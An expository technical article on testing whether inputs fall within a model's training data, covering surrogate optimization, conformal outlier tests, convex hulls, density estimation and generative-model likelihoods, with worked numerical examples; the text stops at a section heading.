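# Deciding whether an input lies within a model's training data in high dimensions

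## What it means for an input to lie within the data

A learned model is a function fitted to examples, and its predictions can be trusted mainly for inputs that resemble those examples. Deciding whether a new input resembles them is an old statistical problem, known as outlier, anomaly or novelty detection. The problem becomes harder when each input has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. It matters most when a computer search picks the inputs, because an ordinary search is not constrained to stay near the examples.

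### Why a search leaves the data

*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setting. An engineer has a fixed set of past designs with a measured value for each, and cannot measure more. She fits a surrogate, a model that predicts the value of any design, by minimising the average squared difference between prediction and measurement. An optimizer then queries the surrogate in place of the real system. It often uses gradient ascent, which starts from one design and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that increases the prediction fastest. The optimizer proposes the final design.

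A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the true value of a design x between 0 and 1 is 4x(1 − x), which peaks at 1 when x = 0.5, and the past designs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The best straight line through those data is roughly 2.4x + 0.11. It stays within 0.11 of the true value over that range, so testing it on more designs from the same range would reveal no large errors. But an optimizer that searches the whole interval for the highest prediction returns x = 1, where the line predicts 2.5 and the true value is 0.

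Every prediction is the true value plus an error, and the optimizer maximizes the sum. Near the data, the errors are small and the true values mostly decide the ranking. Farther out, the errors can exceed any difference in true value, and the optimizer then selects largely for upward error. Downward errors don't balance this out, because the optimizer passes over designs that the surrogate undervalues. Kim and colleagues call the result objective hacking.

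Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues give a less artificial example in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022). They trained a neural network to predict critics' scores for wines from chemical measurements, then solved for the wine with the best predicted score. In the data, as in chemistry, higher acidity goes with lower pH. The optimal wine completely violated this relationship, but it held in a second solution that they constrained to stay close to the recorded wines.

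A model that is accurate on average does not guarantee that an optimizer using it will find a good point. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several impossibility results, including one by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can approximate these functions well on average from a moderate number of samples, and an optimizer that can query them directly minimises them easily. But no algorithm that sees only samples can guarantee a point whose value exceeds the minimum by much less than one half, unless the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in the dimension. This is because the samples almost never reveal the part of the function that determines where the minimum lies. These functions are worst cases constructed for the proof, and an ordinary engineering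 problem may well be easier.

Some disappointment would remain even if the search never left the data. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all truly worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With a thousand such options, it averages about 3.2. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) finds that the effect can persist despite accurate and well-calibrated models, randomised historical data and evaluation on separate samples. Keeping an optimizer near the data limits how large the errors can get, but the optimizer still tends to choose options whose value is overestimated.

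### Support, and what its definition leaves open

The region where a model has data is usually called the support. Formally, the support of a probability distribution is the smallest closed set to which the distribution gives probability one. Equivalently, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability.

This definition is exact but gives almost no help here. The density of a Gaussian is positive everywhere, so its support is the whole space, and even an input a thousand standard deviations from the mean lies inside it. We could instead use the distribution that the dataset itself defines, which puts probability 1/n on each of its n points. Its support is only those n points, so a new draw from the same continuous source will almost surely lie outside it.

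Every practical test therefore requires choosing how far to extend the data beyond the recorded points. In practice, support means the region with enough data to rely on the model, and a support test is a rule that accepts an input as within the data or rejects it. When such a test constrains an optimizer, the accepted inputs form the validity domain, which Shi and colleagues and much of the literature call a trust region. How far to extend the data depends on the function as well as the data. The straight line above is off by 0.2 at x = 0.45 and by 0.6 at x = 0.6, and one cannot tell from the inputs alone where it stops being usable.

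The closest thing to a standard answer is the high-density region, the smallest-volume set that holds a stated share of the probability, such as 95%. To find it, one lowers a density threshold until the points above it together hold 95% of the probability. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, this gives the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) points out that a density is not itself a probability; only its integral over a region is. The definition therefore has to specify a share. The choice of 95% is a convention, and by construction one in twenty ordinary draws falls outside the region.

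An out-of-distribution input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data, but it can still lie among the training data. Suppose familiar inputs come from the standard Gaussian and foreign ones from a Gaussian of the same width centred at 1. About 83% of the foreign inputs then fall between −1.96 and 1.96, the range that contains 95% of the familiar ones. For someone who needs a prediction at a particular point, the input's location matters, not its origin. Experiments mostly test for origin because a researcher can easily label one dataset familiar and another foreign. Neither label fits an optimizer's output well, since it wasn't drawn from a fixed distribution.

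### From a score to a test

Nearly all support tests begin with a score, a number that is larger the stranger an input looks. The score can be the input's distance to the training data, for example, or a number that rises as the estimated density at the input falls. The cleanest way to set a threshold on the score is to use held-out points, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used to build the score. Training points are unsuitable because their scores are too low. For instance, the distance from a training point to the nearest training point is zero, because the nearest point is itself.

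Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard recipe. With n held-out points, the conformal p-value of a new input is

(1 + number of held-out points at least as extreme) / (n + 1),

and the test rejects the input when this falls to the chosen false-rejection rate or below. Take 999 held-out points and a rate of 5%. The test rejects when the count plus one is at most 50, that is, when no more than 49 held-out points look as strange as the new input. The equivalent threshold is the 950th smallest held-out score.

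If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out points, together they are 1,000 interchangeable draws, so the new input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. Fifty of those ranks lead to rejection, so the test rejects such an input 5% of the time, for any score and any distribution, as long as there are no ties. The added 1 counts the new input itself. It also prevents a small held-out set from supporting a strict test. With 18 held-out points, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 5.3%, so a 5% test never rejects anything.

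The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets, so the rate for the one set a user has will differ somewhat. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the exact distribution. For 999 points at 5%, the share of fresh familiar inputs that the test accepts follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution, with mean 95% and standard deviation about 0.7 percentage points. With 99 points the standard deviation is about 2.2 points, so a nominal 5% could easily be 8% in use. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that hold for a stated fraction of held-out sets, though these sometimes catch fewer outliers.

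The procedure guarantees a rejection rate only for fresh data of the same kind, not for foreign inputs. Even a random score unrelated to the input satisfies the guarantee, though it rejects foreign inputs at the same 5% rate as familiar ones. In one of Angelopoulos and Bates's examples, a toxicity model flags online comments using a threshold set on harmless ones, so that on average it flags at most 10% of harmless comments. The share of toxic comments it catches depends entirely on the model, which missed an insult in French.

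A rejected input can still be more likely familiar than foreign. Suppose 1% of inputs are foreign, and the test rejects 60% of those and about 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 60 foreign ones and about 495 familiar ones, so roughly eight in nine rejections are false alarms. The guarantee also applies only to fresh random draws, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by search.

### How researchers compare scores

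To test a score, researchers need a sample of foreign inputs, and they commonly report two numbers. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input is scored as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, and it does not depend on a threshold. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one 100%. The second is the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, which is the share of foreign inputs that still pass when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. A lower rate is better.

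The second name can mislead, because publications differ on which class is "positive". *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar inputs as positive, which gives the definition above and the meaning used in the following sections. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, counts anomalies as positive, so its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. The *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) also counts foreign inputs as positive, but reports the share of them caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the figure used here.

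Both numbers depend on the foreign sample as much as on the score. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The best score for separating two distributions is the ratio of their densities, foreign over familiar, so it changes with the foreign distribution, which nobody knows in practice. In the one-dimensional example with foreign inputs centred at 1, the ratio rises steadily with x, so the ideal score is x itself. High values are then suspicious, and an input at −3 is not flagged. A short calculation compares this score with the more cautious one, distance from 0.

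| Score | Centre of the foreign inputs | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0 | 1 or −1 | 64% | 83% |
| x itself | 1 | 76% | 74% |
| x itself | −1 | 24% | 99.6% |

The specialised score detects the foreign inputs it suits but almost completely fails to detect the opposite kind. A published AUROC therefore measures performance on a particular pair of datasets, and it applies to a new kind of foreign input only to the extent that the new kind resembles the one tested.

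### A test case in 100 dimensions

An artificial example that can be worked out exactly shows much of what is peculiar about high dimensions. The training data are 50,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, so each coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of a point is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 100, and the length is about 10. The lengths have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, and even the shortest of the 50,000 points is typically about 7 long.

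We compare two queries with these data. The first is a new draw from the same Gaussian, so it is familiar by construction, and its length is about 10. The second is the origin, which is the mean of the distribution and the point of highest density, yet the nearest training point is about 7 units away. This example is simpler than real data, whose coordinates depend on one another, but it leaves no doubt about where the data came from.

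The main views of support differ on which inputs lie within the data. On the geometric view, the data enclose a region, usually their convex hull, and an input is inside if it equals a weighted average of training points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The density view, which Nalisnick and colleagues trace to a 1994 proposal by Bishop, is to estimate how densely the data fill each part of the space and reject inputs where the estimate is low. A third view is to accept an input if it lies a short distance from known data points, or from their mean in units of the data's spread. The last view uses predictions instead of geometry. On this view, one trains several models on the same task, with different random starts or different samples of the data, and accepts the inputs on which they agree.

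## The view that support is an enclosed region around the data

The geometric view is attractive mainly because it requires few assumptions. The convex hull depends only on the training points, so the user doesn't have to estimate a density, train a second model or decide what counts as near. The choice of units doesn't matter either, since converting a coordinate from metres to feet rescales the hull along with the points. Membership is binary, and a computer can determine it exactly. An engineer can also write the hull as linear constraints, and a solver that satisfies them cannot return a design outside the hull.

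*Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model* (Brooks, Carroll and Verdini, 1988) compared several common estimates of a regression model's domain with the convex hull of the predictor values. It classified new inputs inside the hull as interpolation and those outside as extrapolation. Courrieu applied the idea to neural networks in 1994, and *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) credits him as the first to use the hull as a validity domain for neural networks.

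King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, introduced the hull to political science, where researchers ask what would happen if a country changed its form of government. Their data had 5,814 points, each describing one country in one year by variables such as infant mortality, trade openness and population density. They switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, and left the other variables unchanged. Only 28.4% of the resulting points lay in the hull of the real data. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland in other respects, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside. The test doesn't use the outcome, so the same result applies to anything a researcher might predict from these variables.

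A test that assumes so little can be too cautious. If the true relationship is known to be a straight line, two exact measurements determine it everywhere, so it doesn't matter whether an input lies inside the hull. King and Zeng (2009) accept in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that their test may be too conservative when a researcher's modelling assumptions are correct, but they reply that researchers are usually not certain of them.

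### From the box to the convex hull

The simplest enclosed region is a box, which limits each coordinate to the range between its lowest and highest training values. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that the vast majority of earlier publications used one. A box works well for simulations run on a dense regular grid, because such data fill it, but records from an industrial plant usually leave parts of it empty.

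A box does not account for how coordinates vary together. Shi and colleagues scale every variable to run from 0 to 1 and confine the search to that range, which is a box, but their optimizer still chose a wine whose acidity and pH were inconsistent with each other. In high dimensions, a box also contains a lot of empty space. In the 100-dimensional test case, each coordinate runs from about −4.2 to 4.2, so the corners of the box are about 42 units from the origin, while the farthest of the 50,000 training points is only about 13 units away from it.

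The convex hull is tighter. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. To test whether a query lies in it, we look for non-negative weights that sum to one and average the training points to the query. Take the training points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), with weights a, b and c, and the query (1, 1). The weights must satisfy

4b = 1, 4c = 1, a + b + c = 1.

The only solution is a = 1/2 and b = c = 1/4. No weight is negative, so the query is inside the hull. For the query (3, 2), the equations give a = −1/4, b = 3/4 and c = 1/2. Because a is negative, this query is outside the hull, although it is inside the box.

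Now add a fourth training point at (3, 3), with weight d. There are four unknowns and still three equations, so the solution is no longer unique. For the query (3, 2), the equations give

a = (2d − 1)/4, b = 3(1 − d)/4, c = (2 − 3d)/4.

All four weights are non-negative whenever d is between 1/2 and 2/3, so the query is now inside. Finding non-negative numbers that satisfy linear equations is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently even when it is large. King and Zeng set the program's objective to zero because any solution proves that the query is inside.

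This approach avoids constructing the hull, which would be infeasible in high dimensions. King and Zeng note that the hull of n points in k dimensions can have on the order of n^(k/2) flat faces. For the test case, that is about 10^235 faces, whereas the linear program has 101 equations and 50,000 unknown weights.

If no suitable weights exist, some weighted sum of the coordinates is higher at the query than at every training point. For (3, 2) and the original three points, the plain sum is 5 at the query and at most 4 in the data. Testing against a box checks each coordinate separately, while testing against the hull in effect checks every weighted sum of them. With hundreds of coordinates, even an ordinary new point may exceed the data on one of these sums. A later section covers the dispute over how often this happens. Zhu and Burer describe a looser version, due to Maragno and colleagues,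 that also accepts points within a chosen distance of the hull, which again requires deciding what counts as near.

### What being inside the hull guarantees

Hull membership is useful for prediction if the true function f does not bend too sharply. Suppose that along any straight line the second derivative of f is between −L and L, and that the query x is the average of training points xᵢ with weights wᵢ. Taylor's theorem gives, for each training point,

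f(xᵢ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·(xᵢ − x) + rᵢ, with |rᵢ| ≤ (L/2)‖xᵢ − x‖²,

where ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f at x. Multiply each equation by its weight and add them up. The slope terms cancel, because the weighted average of the xᵢ is x itself. This leaves

|f(x) − Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ)| ≤ (L/2) Σ wᵢ ‖xᵢ − x‖².

So the true value at x differs from a weighted average of known values by at most L/2 times the weighted average of the squared distances from x to the known points. The function 4x(1 − x) from the previous section has L = 8. If we know only its values at 0 and 0.4, which are 0 and 0.96, their average is 0.48. The true value at the midpoint, 0.2, is 0.64, so the difference is 0.16, which equals the bound. If the known values are at 0.19 and 0.21 instead, the bound falls to 0.0004.

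The bound holds for every valid set of weights, so we can choose the weights that minimize it. The weighted sum of squared distances is linear in the weights, so we can use it in place of the zero objective in the membership program. In the four-point example, the sum is 7 − 6d, which is smallest at d = 2/3, giving a bound of 1.5L. A solver that stopped at d = 1/2 would also correctly report membership, but the bound would be 2L.

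All this concerns the true function, and the optimizer uses a surrogate. If the surrogate is off by at most e at the training points and its own second derivative is at most M in size, the same argument applied to the difference between the two functions limits the surrogate's error at x to

e + ((L + M)/2) Σ wᵢ ‖xᵢ − x‖².

L is rarely known. M may not exist, because a common type of neural network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks.

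The bound changes only gradually as x leaves the hull. Outside the hull, the slope terms still cancel if we allow negative weights, but the bound must then use the weights' absolute values, which sum to more than one. This amplifies errors at the training points, though only slightly when x is just outside. It fits an observation by Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, that a model may predict better just outside the hull, near known points, than inside it where points are sparse. They still expect predictions outside the hull to be harder in most practical cases.

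### Data with a hole in the middle

The distances in the bound are decisive when the data surround an empty space. Programmers often code the time of day as a point on a circle, using the sine and cosine of the hand's angle on a 24-hour dial, so that 23:59 and 00:01 are close together. The training points then form a ring of radius 1. The centre of the ring is halfway between the points for noon and midnight, so it lies in the convex hull, but it doesn't correspond to any time of day.

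Every training point is 1 unit from the centre, so the error bound there is L/2, and more data on the ring cannot reduce it. The error can reach this bound. If the true function is (L/2)(1 − ‖x‖²), which is 0 on the ring and L/2 at the centre, a surrogate that predicts 0 everywhere fits the training data perfectly but is wrong by L/2 at the centre.

King and Zeng knew of this exception. Their main theorem is about distance. If two models agree at a central point of the data and their slopes are at most L₁ and L₂, then at another point they can differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) times the distance between the points. The hull matters only because points outside it are generally farther from the data. King and Zeng therefore also recommend checking how much of the data lies near the query. To measure distance, they divide the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's range and average the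 results.

The test case in 100 dimensions has a similar gap. The hull of the 50,000 points almost certainly contains the origin, because otherwise all the points would lie on one side of some plane through the origin. The hull test therefore accepts the origin, even though every training point is at least about 7 units away from it. That distance makes the bound at the origin at least 24L, and about 50L with points of typical length.

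For these reasons, Schweidtmann and colleagues regard hull membership as necessary but not sufficient for a valid prediction. If Barbiero and colleagues are right that predictions can be valid just outside the hull, membership is not necessary either.

### Regions that follow the data more closely

One remedy is to divide the data into clusters and accept an input that lies in the hull of at least one of them. This removes the empty space between two separate clusters. A ring is one connected cluster, so it has to be cut into arcs to exclude its empty center. With eight equal arcs, the hulls extend inward only to about 0.92 of the ring's radius. Schweidtmann and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues built such unions of hulls into optimization problems in 2016, but that the method becomes impractical when there are very many points or dimensions.

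A hole is also hard to notice when the data has too many dimensions to plot. Schweidtmann and colleagues use persistent homology, a method for finding holes and clusters in a set of points. It links every pair of points closer than a distance ε, fills in every triangle whose corners are linked, and records how the shape changes as ε grows. For 12 points evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, the links close into a loop at ε = 0.52, and the triangles fill the hole at ε = 1.73. A hole that lasts over such a wide range of ε is probably a real feature of the data. If they find holes or separate clusters, they replace the hull with a one-class support vector machine.

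Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed this method for finding a simple region that a new draw from the data's distribution leaves with at most a chosen probability. In its usual form, it accepts an input x if

Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ.

Each term is a bump centred on a training point. Its height is the weight αᵢ, and its width shrinks as γ grows. The accepted region is wherever the bumps add up to at least ρ. Training chooses weights that sum to one and avoids placing large ones on points close to one another. Most of the weight therefore goes to points near the edge, called support vectors, and points well inside get zero. The user also sets ν, an upper limit on the fraction of training points left outside and a lower limit on the fraction that become support vectors. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, at most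 50 are outside and at least 50 are support vectors. Being able to leave some points outside is an advantage over the hull, which a single bad record can stretch a long way.

Whether the method detects a hole depends on γ. For the 12 points on the ring, symmetry makes all the heights equal to 1/12, and the threshold ρ equals the score at a training point. With γ = 4, the threshold is 0.144 and the centre scores 0.018, so the test rejects the centre and accepts only a thin band along the ring. With γ = 0.1, the bumps are so wide that the centre scores 0.905 against a threshold of 0.827, and the test accepts it. Schweidtmann and colleagues reverse these two effects when they describe γ. They also say that γ is difficult to choose automatically. Unlike the hull, the region changes with the units of the coordinates, because γ applies to distances.

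The isolation forest, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2008, uses random cuts instead of distances. Each tree starts with a random sample of the training data, splits it in two at a random value of a random coordinate, and keeps splitting the parts in the same way. Unusual points tend to end up alone after few cuts. For example, with the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, a first cut placed at random between 0 and 10 has a 70% chance of isolating the 10, while isolating the 1 takes at least two cuts. An input's path length is the number of cuts it passes through before reaching an undivided part, and the forest rejects an input if its average path length over all trees is short. When Shi and colleagues turned the forest into a validity domain, they instead required the path to be longer than a fixed threshold in every tree, so a single short path is enough to reject an input.

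Each cut involves one coordinate, so the parts are boxes, and a tree accepts a collection of them. This region can follow bends and gaps that a hull would cover, and rescaling a coordinate does not affect it. But all the cuts lie within the range of the data, so the outermost boxes extend outward without limit. In the example, an input of 1,000 follows the same path as the training point 10. If a point at the edge of the data passes the test, so does every point directly beyond it, so the forest also needs a box around the data.

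## The view that support is where the data are dense

A hull depends only on the outermost points, so it covers any empty space between them. A density test uses all the points, so it can exclude the centre of a ring, keep separate clusters apart and follow a curved band of data.

### Why a model is unreliable where data are sparse

Bishop (1994) wrote in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* that industrial use of neural networks was limited because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important source of errors and tested a numerical measure of novelty on an application that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

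The way a model is trained explains why novelty matters. With plenty of data, least-squares training in effect minimises

∫ p(x) (ŷ(x) − f(x))² dx,

where p is the density of the training inputs, ŷ the model and f the true function. Errors count in proportion to the density. If 0.1% of the data fall in some region, an error of 3 throughout that region adds 0.009 to the total, about as much as an error of 0.095 everywhere. Training therefore does little to remove large errors where data are rare.

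Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995) derived a more exact relationship in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, and they credit Bishop with conjecturing it. For example, a model might divide the input space into bins and predict, for each bin, the average of the n measurements that fell there. If each measurement has noise variance σ², the prediction has variance σ²/n. With N training points and a bin of volume V, n is about N·p(x)·V, so the variance is inversely proportional to the density p(x). Williams and colleagues show that this holds approximately for a wider class of models, and they found the same pattern in experiments with one and two inputs.

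They also point out that the relationship holds at best where data are dense, and there measurement noise matters far more than the uncertainty they calculate. Their analysis supports rejecting low-density inputs in general but doesn't provide a threshold.

A classifier's confidence cannot replace a density estimate. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes a rule that rejects an input when its most probable class is not probable enough. This rule detects ambiguous inputs but misses unfamiliar ones that lie far from the boundary between the classes. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs with variance 1, centred at 1 and −1. The probability of the first class at x is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 0 it is one half, and the rule rejects the input. At x = 10 it is above 0.99999999, so the rule accepts the input, although the density there is about 5 × 10^(−19).

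### Estimating the density from a sample

The simplest way to estimate the density at a point x is to count the training points near it. As *Applied Smoothing Techniques* explains, the probability of landing within h of x is about 2h times the density at x, so the share of training points within h of x, divided by 2h, estimates the density. For example, if the training points are 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9 and h is 1, two of the five lie within h of 8.5, so the estimated density there is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

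This estimate jumps whenever a point enters or leaves the window. The kernel estimator, one of the methods that Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, surveys, avoids the jumps by placing a smooth bump on every training point and averaging the bumps:

f̂(x) = (1/(n·h^d)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here n is the number of points, d is the number of coordinates, K is the shape of each bump, often a standard Gaussian, and the bandwidth h sets its width. With h = 1, a bump contributes 0.399 at its own centre, 0.242 at distance 1, 0.054 at distance 2 and 0.004 at distance 3. The estimate at x = 1 is therefore (0.242 + 0.399 + 0.242)/5 = 0.177. At x = 5, the nearest points are 3 units away and the estimate is 0.002. Both inputs lie in the convex hull, which runs from 0 to 9.

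To turn the estimate into a test, we accept inputs in its 95% high-density region, where the estimate is above about 0.026. This region is two intervals, from −1.6 to 3.6 and from 6.4 to 10.6. It excludes the gap between the clusters and extends a little beyond the outermost points.

The high-density region of the true distribution may differ from the estimated one, so it is safer to set the threshold using held-out points. Each training point's own bump raises the density estimate at that point. At x = 9, for example, the point's own bump accounts for 0.080 of the estimated 0.128.

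The result depends heavily on the bandwidth:

| Bandwidth h | Estimate at 0.5 | Estimate at 1 | Estimate at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000006 | 0.798 | 0 (to many decimals) |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.063 |

With h = 0.1, the estimate consists of five separate spikes, and almost any threshold rejects 0.5, even though it lies between two close training points. With h = 4, the bumps fill the gap, and the estimate at 5 is higher than the 0.061 at the training point 0. Choosing γ for the one-class support vector machine poses the same difficulty. If all the machine's weights are equal, its score is a Gaussian kernel estimate up to a constant factor, with γ = 1/(2h²). Jones and colleagues (1996) compared automatic ways of choosing the bandwidth and recommended one that estimates the best value from the data.

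Fitting a small number of Gaussians takes less computation than using one bump per point. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) built such a mixture from records of a system's normal states, adding Gaussians as needed, and used it to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

### The cost in high dimensions

A wide bump blurs the density, which adds a squared error that grows roughly as h⁴, where h is the bump's width. A narrow bump averages over few points, which adds a variance of roughly 1/(n·h^d) for n points in d dimensions. The best width balances the two and shrinks as n^(−1/(4+d)), which gives a mean squared error proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)). Halving that error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten dimensions, and 67 million times as much in 100.

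Silverman illustrates the cost by asking how many points it takes to estimate the density of a standard Gaussian at its centre with a mean squared relative error below 0.1, so that a typical estimate is off by about 30%. For a Gaussian kernel, this error is exactly

(1 − (1 + h²)^(−d/2))² + (1/n)·[(h²(2 + h²))^(−d/2) − (1 + h²)^(−d)].

Choosing the best h for each dimension gives these sample sizes:

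| Dimensions | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10^93 |

The 100-dimensional test case has 50,000 points, far too few to estimate the density accurately. But a support test is easier, because it only has to rank inputs correctly around the threshold. Real data may also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

### A density test for models of materials

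In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried kernel density estimates on models that predict the properties of materials. They preferred density to simple distances because a point near one stray training example can look as close to the data as a point near many.

Their bump falls to exactly zero one bandwidth from its center. To score an input, they divide its estimated density by the highest estimate at any training point and subtract the result from 1. The score is 0 at the densest training point and 1 where no training point lies within a bandwidth. They tested four types of model on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset. In addition to leaving out random fifths of each dataset, as is usual, they grouped the data into clusters and left out whole clusters to get inputs unlike the training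 data.

A prediction counted as good if its error was smaller than the average error from always predicting the mean. For random forests predicting how easily impurity atoms move through metals, 57% of all predictions were good. With the best cutoff, 96% of the accepted predictions were good, and the test kept 89% of the good ones. For random forests predicting the critical temperatures of superconductors, the best cutoff accepted essentially everything, so the share of good predictions stayed at 62%. The same thing happened in seven of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

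This is partly because they chose cutoffs that maximized the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted predictions that are good and the share of good predictions that are accepted. When 62% of predictions are good, accepting every prediction already gives an F1 of 0.77. The ranking was more informative than these cutoffs suggest, since it separated good from bad predictions better than the baseline in all 20 combinations.

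Density was much better at predicting the average error of a group. When Schultz and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bins by score, a single cutoff perfectly separated the good bins from the bad ones in 16 of the 20 combinations. They caution that the binning and the choice of cutoff may make this result look better than it is.

The best cutoff was often 1.00. At that cutoff, the test accepts an input exactly when at least one training point lies within a bandwidth of it, so it is a test of distance to the nearest training point rather than of density.

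The researchers also tested whether the score could distinguish chemically foreign materials from familiar ones. It separated 15 copper, aluminium and unusual iron alloys from the training steels almost perfectly. It did worse on the impurity data, where a cutoff strict enough that 95% of the accepted materials were familiar let in only 20% of the familiar materials.

More features made the test slightly worse. On the impurity data, F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000. This drop is much smaller than would be expected from the Gaussian sample sizes, probably because the features all derive from the properties of two elements and so depend strongly on one another. Schultz and colleagues still recommend selecting a modest number of features. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*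 (2024) describes online models for 33 materials properties that run this test on every new input.

### Generative models that compute a likelihood

The kernel estimator needs so much data because it assumes little more than a smooth density. Stronger assumptions can reduce the amount needed. If we know that the 100-dimensional test data are Gaussian, we need to estimate only 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. With 50,000 points, the estimated log-density of a fresh draw is too low by only about 0.05 nats on average. A difference of one nat in log-density is a factor of e, or about 2.7, in density.

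Images and molecules do not follow Gaussian distributions, but neural networks can learn some of their structure. A deep generative model is a network that learns to produce new examples like its training data. Several kinds can also compute or bound the likelihood of a given input, so researchers hoped to use them for density tests on inputs with thousands of coordinates.

Autoregressive models predict one coordinate at a time from those before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood exactly:

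log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

If a model gives the three pixels of a black-and-white image probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the image's probability is their product, 0.36. For larger images, researchers usually report the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of coordinates, which is called bits per dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so a difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension means a factor of about 2^307 in likelihood.

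A normalizing flow is an invertible function g that turns an input into a code of the same dimension, whose distribution is a simple one such as a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the input's likelihood exactly:

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the density of the codes and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g at x. The second term accounts for stretching. If g halves a single coordinate, for example, inputs are spread over twice the length of their codes, and the density is half as high. Computing the determinant of a large matrix is slow in general, so many flows use layers for which it is just a product of diagonal entries.

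A variational autoencoder produces an input x from a code z, which usually has far fewer dimensions. Its likelihood is an average over all possible codes, which is too expensive to compute exactly. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z|x) over codes likely to have produced x, which gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the proposed codes reproduce the input. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises proposals that differ from the distribution of codes assumed in advance. The bound falls short of the true log-likelihood when the encoder proposes the wrong codes, so a low value can result from a poor encoder rather than an unlikely input. An optimizer can also search the smaller space of codes, as a later section describes.

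Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an input until only noise remains. Treating the noisy versions as codes gives a lower bound like the autoencoder's, with a term for each step. Alternatively, one can replace the random process with a smooth flow dx/dt = v(x, t) that has the same distribution at each time. The likelihood is then

log p₀(x₀) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt,

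where x_T is the point that the input reaches at the final time T, and the divergence ∇·v measures how fast the flow spreads nearby points apart. This is the change-of-variables formula in continuous form. It gives the exact likelihood for the learned flow, apart from numerical error.

Even with an exact likelihood, a density test can favor a point far from all the training data. In the 100-dimensional test case, the log-density at distance r from the origin is −50·log(2π) − r²/2. This is about −92 nats at the origin and −142 nats at a typical draw, so the density at the origin is higher by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. The 95% high-density region is a ball of radius 11.2 around the origin. A density test therefore accepts the origin more readily than any other point, although no training point is near it. Nalisnick and colleagues found that deep generative models can also assign higher likelihoods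 to images from a different dataset than to images from the one they were trained on.

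## The view that support is closeness to known data

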